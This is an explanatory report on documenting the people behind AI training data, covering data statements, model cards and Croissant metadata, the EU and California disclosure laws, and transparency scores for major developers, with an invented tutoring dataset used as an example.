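Emily Bender and Batya Friedman of the University of Washington proposed data statements in 2018. A data statement is a structured description of a language dataset that identifies who wrote, spoke and labelled its contents. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Bender and Friedman were concerned that developers use data from particular populations to build technology for other people. They argued that data statements could help researchers state more precisely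 where their results apply.

A second version followed in 2021, after a workshop with researchers who build datasets. It was part of an effort to spread the format, which McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe in *Data Statements*. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, set out a third version, which draws on research with Deaf and Indigenous communities. They recommend starting the statement before collecting any data, because details about people take planning to collect. Three of its 17 parts describe groups most directly:

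- Language varieties: a standard tag such as en-US, plus a description in words. McMillan-Major and Bender prefer "Northeastern American English" to "American English" where it applies.
- Language users: the writers' or speakers' number, age, gender, ethnicity, social and economic status, first languages and proficiency.
- Annotators: the same details, plus relevant training. This part also covers the people who wrote the annotators' instructions.

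*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Gebru and colleagues, offers a list of questions for datasets of any kind, meant to help people choose suitable data and avoid accidentally misusing it. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), one of the questions is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by gender or race. A builder can truthfully answer "no" even if one group wrote nearly everything in the dataset, because the question is about labels in the data.

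*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell and colleagues, introduced the model card, a document about the model itself. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the card's nine sections. One section reports test results separately by factors such as demographic group, and by combinations of these factors, because an overall average can hide a failure for one group. One of the two example cards in the 2018 paper was for a smile detector.

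Annotators' demographics can also influence their judgements, such as what they consider offensive, according to research cited in *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). (NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of how computers handle human language.) Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) proposed *CrowdWorkSheets* to document a developer's decisions about annotating a dataset, from how to word the task and whom to recruit to how to release the results.

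Software cannot easily compare documents written as free prose, so Croissant, a format from the AI consortium MLCommons, puts information about a dataset into named fields. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that Google's dataset search engine already uses similar tags to index datasets. The Open Data Institute (ODI) counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. However, as Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CroissantMiner*, a platform can work out only structural details from the files, so someone still has to supply the information about people.

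Croissant is better suited to recording the demographics of annotators than those of writers. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an extension for responsible AI, includes a field for annotators' demographics. Its text also mentions a field for the people a dataset represents or comes from, but its table of fields omits it, and the specification states that inclusion was "not the focus" of the first release. In version 1.1, MLCommons (2026) added machine-readable records of where data came from, but the 30 fields that Arda and colleagues list for that version include none specifically for writers' demographics. The closest is a general field for sensitive attributes such as gender, language and culture.

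### An entry for an invented tutoring dataset

Suppose a Canadian company trains a maths tutor on a dataset called Fraction Chats. Both are invented. An entry based on the third version of data statements, with the raters' instructions written out, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | 9,000 homework conversations about fractions between students and human tutors, from 2025, for training an AI tutor |
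| Language varieties | en-CA: informal Canadian English, as students in Toronto type it |
| Writers: students | 640 students aged 11–14 at 14 schools. Self-reported first language: English 68%, Punjabi 9%, Mandarin 7%, other 16%. No data on family income |
| Writers: tutors | 38 people aged 22–61, all with teaching qualifications from Ontario |
| Synthetic text | A language model wrote 6,000 alternative tutor replies. Nothing known about the writers of its training text |
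| Raters | 24 former teachers, 15 in Canada and 9 in the Philippines. Three rated each pair of replies |
| Instructions to raters | "Prefer the reply that gets the student to explain her thinking before it gives a method. Mark down replies of more than 80 words." |
| Filters | Removed conversations that ended without a correct answer |
| Known gaps | No rural schools, no students in their first year of English, no measure of learning |

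A head teacher in Nairobi is considering the tutor. Her school teaches maths in English, and her teachers demonstrate a method before students practise it. She can see from the entry that no Kenyan school took part and that the raters rewarded a different way of teaching, so she can ask the company whether the tutor can explain first. The filter also gives her reason for caution, because it removed the students who stayed stuck, and those may be the ones she most wants to help.

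The company could answer some of her other questions by adding a line. For example, she might ask whether raters in the Philippines and Canada preferred different replies, and Croissant has a field for that kind of analysis. The company could also say whether the tutors mostly taught children from well-off families, if it had asked about income. But no entry about Fraction Chats could show whether the tutor understands students who mix English with Swahili, whether those students would learn more with it, or how much these 9,000 conversations changed a model that had already learned from billions of web pages.

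Some published entries are just as detailed. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), a dataset of judgements about warmth and competence, reports that 47.2% of its annotators were born in the United States and 38.9% in the United Kingdom. All gave English as their primary language. A reader in Nairobi could tell that the judgements come mainly from people born in those two countries.

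### Text whose authors nobody knows

The tutoring company could ask its students about themselves, but nobody can do that with everyone who wrote the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Even small collections of online text have the same problem. *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in User-Generated Content* (2023) includes a data statement for a set of English tweets. The researchers could not contact the writers or tell which type of English they used, and knew only that Twitter required users to be at least 13. The statement gives much more detail about the four annotators, including their age, gender, ethnicity and social class. Projects that use web data can often describe the few people who worked on them better than the people who wrote the text.

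The languages in a dataset don't establish where its contributors come from. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of online comments in languages including Meitei, Bangla and Hindi, calls it a "safe assumption" that Indians and Bangladeshis wrote many of them, but says the researchers have no data to support this. *CS-Dialogue* (2025), a set of recorded conversations in Mandarin and English, does give 30 regions of origin for its 200 speakers. It warns readers not to treat a region as a dialect or native language, because the project had not systematically kept that information.

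Broader categories also depend on someone's choices, and a count by region would look quite different under another scheme. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024), for example, has a table of 110 cultures that groups Ghana with Algeria as "African-Islamic" and South Africa with the United States as "English Speaking".

A developer could instead use a classifier to guess each author's background from names or writing style. Small groups make this especially inaccurate. Suppose a group wrote 2% of a corpus, and the classifier recognises 90% of its documents but also wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else's to it. The share it labels as the group's is

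0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

The group seems to have written 6.7% of the corpus, more than three times its true share, and other people wrote 73% of the documents labelled as the group's. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the estimated share, but not the individual labels.

The labels are also a risk to privacy, since they can attach an ethnicity or religion to someone who never disclosed one. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend estimating demographics from studies of a relevant population, such as surveys of Wikipedia editors, instead of inferring them with classifiers. They also advise builders to report figures for the whole dataset and to use ranges for small communities. This protects people better, but Wikipedia editors as a whole may differ from those who wrote the articles in a particular dataset.

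Synthetic text has no human author to describe. For a dataset that is entirely synthetic, McMillan-Major and Bender suggest describing the people behind the generating model's training data, if that information is available. When the model learned from the web, those people are the same unknown authors. They also tell builders who reuse existing datasets to document only the immediate source. Readers can then trace sources from one statement to the next until they reach a dataset without one. Developers who crawl the web often can't tell which pages a model wrote, so they don't know which parts of the corpus to document as synthetic.

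### Counting sites, reading samples and publishing rules

Developers can describe a web corpus without identifying its authors, for example by counting the documents from each website. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* matched addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 against lists of state media sites. This works because state outlets, unlike most websites, have a known owner and country. Even a careful count can omit countries with little text, as this dataset did by excluding those with 10,000 pages or fewer.

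News is easier to trace than most web text. *MAPLE* (2026) uses a news corpus that gives every article's web address and country of origin. The corpus has about 10 million documents from America, 7.5 million from Asia, 5.6 million from Europe and 4 million from Africa. In some experiments, the model is trained on each article together with its address and country. The country listed is the publisher's, and the reporter may live elsewhere.

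Researchers can also look for varieties within a language. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six pretraining corpora, ranging from unpublished novels and Wikipedia to large web collections, for a bias towards American English. Such an audit can measure the English in a text without information about who wrote it, but it may count an Indian author who writes for an American website as American.

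Auditors can also have people read a random sample. This gives good estimates for large groups but can miss small ones. If a community wrote one document in 10,000, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of its work is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Yet a community with that share of the FineWeb collections would have written about 3 million documents. Auditors can reduce the problem by sampling each language or type of website separately, if the community's writing is concentrated in one of them.

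Developers know which word lists they used, what text they gave a quality filter as its standard, how many pages in each language the filter removed, and what they told the raters. Data statements already have places for filtering steps and links to annotation guidelines. For a web corpus, these records may be more useful than a guess about who wrote the pages, because they show the developer's own choices and put nobody's privacy at risk. A reader who knew that a filter's standard was Wikipedia and books could at least suspect that it would remove some students' writing, as happened with the high-school newspapers.

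### Describing the data and testing the model

A description of the data shows what a developer put into a model and a test of its outputs shows how it behaves, but neither is a reliable guide to the other. In Jinnai's experiment with Japanese moral norms, for example, a count of languages would have led to the wrong conclusion, and only a test of the model could reveal that. Tests also cover the combined effect of all training stages, including those the developer hasn't described.

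But people find only the failures they test for, and a group that is missing from the training data is often missing from the tests too. If the head teacher in Nairobi finds that the tutor never explains a method first, her test won't show why. She can find a likely cause in the raters' instructions, which the company can then change. A data description is also useful before there is a model to test, when a developer can still recruit other raters or visit a rural school.

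Model cards were an attempt to make testing by group routine, but they suit single-task models better than general-purpose ones. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models. A smile detector does one job, and every photograph has a right answer, so a developer can report its accuracy for each group. A chatbot gives advice, marks essays and teaches fractions, often with no single right answer. To report how well its advice matches each group's norms, the developer would need to know what people in that group think, for each kind of advice.

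If the training data is open, researchers can connect the two kinds of evidence. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B for phrases from the model's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. For answers in other languages, a larger share of the matches came from the later stages. A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and pretraining would supply most matches anyway because it has far more text. But the search gives researchers specific documents whose effect they could test.

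A school comparing finished tutors will probably learn more from a short test with its own students' work than from any description of the data. The developer needs the description more than the school does, because it can't work out from a bad test result alone which data to collect next.

### How much of this people fill in

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that in July 2022 only 40% of models and 28% of datasets on Hugging Face had a documentation card with any content. The documentation that exists tends to cover technical matters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 model cards included the model's architecture and computing requirements. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that, across 100 popular datasets, how to use the data was the best documented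 subject and the process that produced the data was among the worst.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues provide the best figures on annotators, having used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers from leading NLP conferences and a journal. On a smaller set, the model's labels matched the researchers' final labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (79.2%). The table shows the share of tasks for which the papers gave each detail.

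| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Instructions available | 20.1% | 39.8% |

Even these low figures may be too high for the field as a whole, because the researchers selected papers that mentioned annotation in the title or abstract. The conferences introduced a checklist on responsible research in 2022, but there was no clear jump in reporting, which had already been improving and improved more slowly afterwards. Papers also gave fewer details about people who judged a model's outputs than about people who built a dataset, so readers often know less about the people whose opinions decide which model is better.

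Arda and colleagues found more documentation of annotators than Kunilovskaya and colleagues did, in papers about datasets, many of them popular. Of 102 papers that people had checked, 43% included some information about annotators' demographics, compared with 30% of 500 papers processed only by a model. Arda and colleagues counted any entry in the demographics field, whereas Kunilovskaya and colleagues required an age range or country, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. Most papers named the language of the data (81% and 93%). Crowdsourced datasets tend to have less complete documentation (*AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.384), although *CrowdWorkSheets* would be most useful for them.

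Conferences can make documentation a condition of submission. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required Croissant metadata files with responsible-AI fields for datasets. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) says that reviewers would see a flag on any submission without them. Its examples are limitations, possible biases and intended use, so an author might satisfy the rule without describing any annotators. Models can help by extracting the fields from a paper, as Arda and colleagues had them do, but they can't recover what the paper leaves out. In the human-checked papers from that study, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields had no answer to extract.

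There is much less evidence about readers. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that datasheets and model cards had each been cited more than 2,000 times. This shows that researchers know the formats, but not that anyone uses them to choose data. People who work with voice data, interviewed for *Right the docs* (2023), wanted to know how voices varied within a dataset so that they could balance it. One warned that overlooking such variation "becomes a big problem". These specialists build systems, and their needs differ from those of a head teacher who has to choose one.

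A reader who relies on a document also needs it to be current. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that people can make harmful decisions based on outdated documentation. If the company behind Fraction Chats later added conversations from Kenyan schools but didn't update the entry, the head teacher might reject a tutor that had become much better suited to her students.

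## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Data statements, datasheets and model cards are voluntary, and developers often leave them incomplete. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. Both laws deal mostly with matters such as copyright and personal data, and only the EU rules mention languages and regions.

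### The European template

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training, and developers of free, open-source models must publish one too. The summary doesn't have to cover web pages that a model looks up while answering, although these pages can slant an answer.

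Three fields bear most directly on whose language went into a model:

- Linguistic characteristics: a description of the languages in the data, "focusing in particular on EU official languages".
- Other relevant characteristics: "national/regional or demographic specificities of the training data", but only where the information is "readily available" and it is relevant and practicable to give it.
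- Crawled web pages: a description of the content, "including its geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics".

None of these fields requires numbers. A company could truthfully list English, Swahili and 100 other languages whether Swahili made up 5% of the text or 0.005%. Readers can't work out the amounts from the total size either, because companies only have to pick one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission chose not to require companies to disclose the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets.

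Companies can also leave small collections unnamed. A company has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data the company used for that type of content. If its public text came to 10 trillion tokens, a collection of 200 billion tokens of Indonesian would fall below the limit and need only a general description. For pages it crawled itself, the company must list the top 10% of website domains by amount of content, which would probably leave out a village newspaper.

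The template puts data from human raters under "other sources", along with material such as scanned books. Companies describe this data in their own words, and the template has no field for the raters' countries or instructions. It is stricter about text written by other models, and companies must name any such model that is on the market. This is useful because an assistant can learn much of its behaviour from other models' answers, as Olmo 3 did.

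Most of the European Commission's aims for the summary concern people who want to enforce their rights, such as copyright holders. Another aim is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and respect "language and cultural diversity". A list of languages is a weak basis for that assessment if it doesn't give each language's share of the data.

The duty to publish summaries has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

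The AI Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law gives companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. The law did not delay the Article 53 duties, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

### California's law and the xAI case

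California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires companies to post a high-level summary of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law lists 12 categories of information and covers systems released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Companies must, among other things, describe their sources, state when they collected the data, and state whether it includes copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). None of the 12 categories is specifically about languages, countries or the people who rated answers.

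Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AB2013 three days before it took effect. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI claims the law is unconstitutional because it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and because it compels speech, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026).

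In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, during xAI's case against it. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The lawyer Loring (2026) points out that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional. The case then went to an appeals court. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected a ruling before the end of the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

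### The summaries published so far

Companies responded slowly to the European duty. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), Open Future criticized OpenAI and Google for publishing only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five public summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

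By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 public summaries and thought another 20 were missing. The prospect of fines seems to have increased the number of summaries but done less to improve their content. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports typical grades of C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness.

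Those grades depend on the group's own reading of the law, but some omissions are clear. No company had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most companies named Common Crawl without giving the version, so readers can't look up which pages it contained. Lists of websites would have been especially useful here, because national domain endings such as .ke give a rough idea of which countries' sites a company used.

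### The Transparency Index's scores for data and labour

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023, covers much more than the two laws. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, using one leading model from each. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each criterion independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by 9.7 points on average.

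The template and the Index cover different details about whose language and judgements went into a model.

| Detail | EU template | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | A description, without shares | The share of every language with at least 1% of the text |
| Countries or regions | A description, in some fields only if practicable | Not covered |
| Human workers | A general description of their data | Where they live, their pay and their protections |
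| Instructions to workers | Not covered | Covered for the five largest sources |
| Results by language | Not covered | Not covered |

Five of the criteria cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether someone else could rebuild it. Companies scored lowest in this area, averaging 15%, and eight met none of the five. They averaged 31% on another 12 criteria, which cover how they acquire data.

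The three labour criteria are among those 12, so labour has no separate score. IBM met all three. AI21 Labs must have too, since the only acquisition point it missed was for licensed data. OpenAI met one of the 12, so it met at most one labour criterion. A company can earn some points by stating that it doesn't use a certain kind of data, so a company with a high score hasn't always given a detailed description.

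Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the drop could be due to changes in the criteria, because 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. However, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, which does point to less openness.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoided the problem of changing criteria by applying the same 24 criteria to 41 model releases, looking only at pretraining. They compared each release with the previous one in its family. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. A lower score may only mean that the company neither repeated an old description nor said that it still applied.

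### Six developers compared

The table combines the Index's results for five companies with findings up to August 2026 from the AI Accountability Lab and from Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the EU summaries. The last row covers Apertus, a fully open Swiss model. The Index scores only companies, so the details of Apertus's data come from Islam and Zaman.

| Developer and model | Acquisition and labour, of 12 | Properties of the data disclosed | EU summary |
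|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | None | Separate summaries for different models |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | None | For GPT-5.6 Luna but not GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | None | One summary for a family of models |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | Size | For Muse Spark |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2 | Size | None found |
| Swiss AI, Apertus | Not scored | Size, and where to get the data | Yes |

The models in the first column are from 2025. DeepSeek's documents have not improved since then, though other developers' may have. Its early models met six of Islam and Zaman's 24 criteria, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, met three. The AI Accountability Lab found an EU summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

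None of the six developers met the Index's standard for language shares. The standard requires a company to give each share to two significant figures and explain how it identified the languages, so some of the six may have given partial figures. Only two of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined met the standard, one of which was Meta's Llama 2. For Llama 3.1, Meta described a tool that recognises 176 languages, but the only relevant figure it gave was that 8% of the data was "multilingual".

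Meta became less specific about its training data sources. For the first Llama, it named seven sources and gave the share of each, including 67% from Common Crawl. For Llama 2, it said only that the data was a new mix from publicly available sources.

Fully open projects did no better on language shares. None of the 14 in the audit, including OLMo 3 and Apertus, met the standard. But anyone with enough skill and storage can download their data and count the languages, which is impossible with Claude or Gemini.

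The companies' documents contain little about raters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes less about them than OpenAI published about its InstructGPT raters. Each company also decides whether to publish results by language, because neither law requires it. Anthropic published far more of these results in a separate study of values in 20 languages than in the system card.

### Reasons for withholding details

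The mix of training data helps determine how good a model is, and a rival could copy a mix that took years of experiments to find. This is the core of xAI's complaint, and the European Commission accepted a version of this argument when it left the exact mix out of the template. IBM still met all of the Index's data criteria, which proves that a company can. But IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build, so its example is weak evidence of what a leading laboratory would lose by disclosing as much.

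*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that more openness about how companies collect data and sign exclusive contracts could help new competitors. This would benefit the public, but established companies want to avoid it.

Wan and colleagues note that copyright suits give developers another reason not to disclose their data sources, because a publisher can use a list of sources to help prove that a company copied its work. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Copyright holders favor disclosure for the same reason, and the EU requires the summaries partly for their benefit. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources involved in current lawsuits.

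Developers also cite safety, security and privacy as reasons to withhold information, according to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026). A full list of crawled sites might help someone plant text for the next model to learn from, and details about a small group of raters could identify them. But companies don't always treat security as a reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both disclose how they protect their models from theft, even though they cite security when withholding other details.

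Most of these objections concern naming sources. A company that published only coarse language shares, such as 1% Korean and 0.1% Swahili, would tell its rivals little, give publishers no evidence and identify nobody. Publishing the number of raters in each country would be almost as harmless. Instructions to raters are a harder case, because they contain what a company has learned about producing good answers. A company could also object that language shares can mislead people, as they would have in Jinnai's experiment with Japanese moral norms, but that is a reason to publish other details with them, such as who wrote and rated the text.

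Another compromise is to show the data only to an auditor, who could check whether a summary is true, as its readers cannot. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can already require companies to hand over documents. However, a confidential audit doesn't help a school choose a tutor, and an official looking for copyright problems may never count the languages in the data. An auditor who published coarse figures would solve both problems. Such access is rare so far. Developers named no independent organisation with direct access to the data for any of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit.

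### What a ministry could learn before buying a tutor

Suppose an education ministry in East Africa wants a maths tutor for schools that teach in Swahili and English, and several companies offer tutors built on the models in the table. The ministry can read the public EU summaries, but it first has to work out which one applies to each tutor's model. GPT-5.6 Sol had no summary of its own in August, and Google's summary covered a whole family of models.

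A tutoring company that trains a model further may have to publish a summary too, but only of the data it added. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, notes that a fine-tuned model can lack the documentation of the model it came from. Of the 39 models it assessed, only seven had full documentation of how their developers selected and prepared the data.

| The ministry's question | What the documents might tell it | What it would have to test |
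|---|---|---|
| Did the model learn from Swahili? | Whether Swahili is on the list of languages, but seldom how much there was | Mistakes in Swahili explanations |
| Did any text come from East Africa? | Usually nothing | Whether examples fit local money, names and lessons |
| Which way of teaching did raters reward? | The company's general principles, but seldom the raters' instructions | Whether the tutor explains or asks questions, and whether a teacher can change this |
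| Do students learn more with it? | Nothing | A classroom trial, like the one in Sierra Leone |

Even the first answer could mislead the ministry. The template directs companies to focus on official EU languages, so a model might handle Swahili well even if its summary doesn't mention the language. If the tutor uses an open model such as Apertus, the ministry could pay a university to search its training data for Swahili text and see which sites it came from.

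A basic test of the tutor's Swahili would cost less. Suppose teachers put 200 typical student questions to the tutor in each language, and find mistakes in 10% of the English answers and 20% of the Swahili ones. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.07

The tutor is therefore probably 3 to 17 percentage points worse in Swahili. The ministry could find this out in a few days without reading any summaries. It would still need details from the company to judge whether more Swahili text or more Swahili-speaking raters would help.

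A ministry that buys for thousands of schools could make such details a condition of the contract. On the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks. The evidence is weak, since it comes from only four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.
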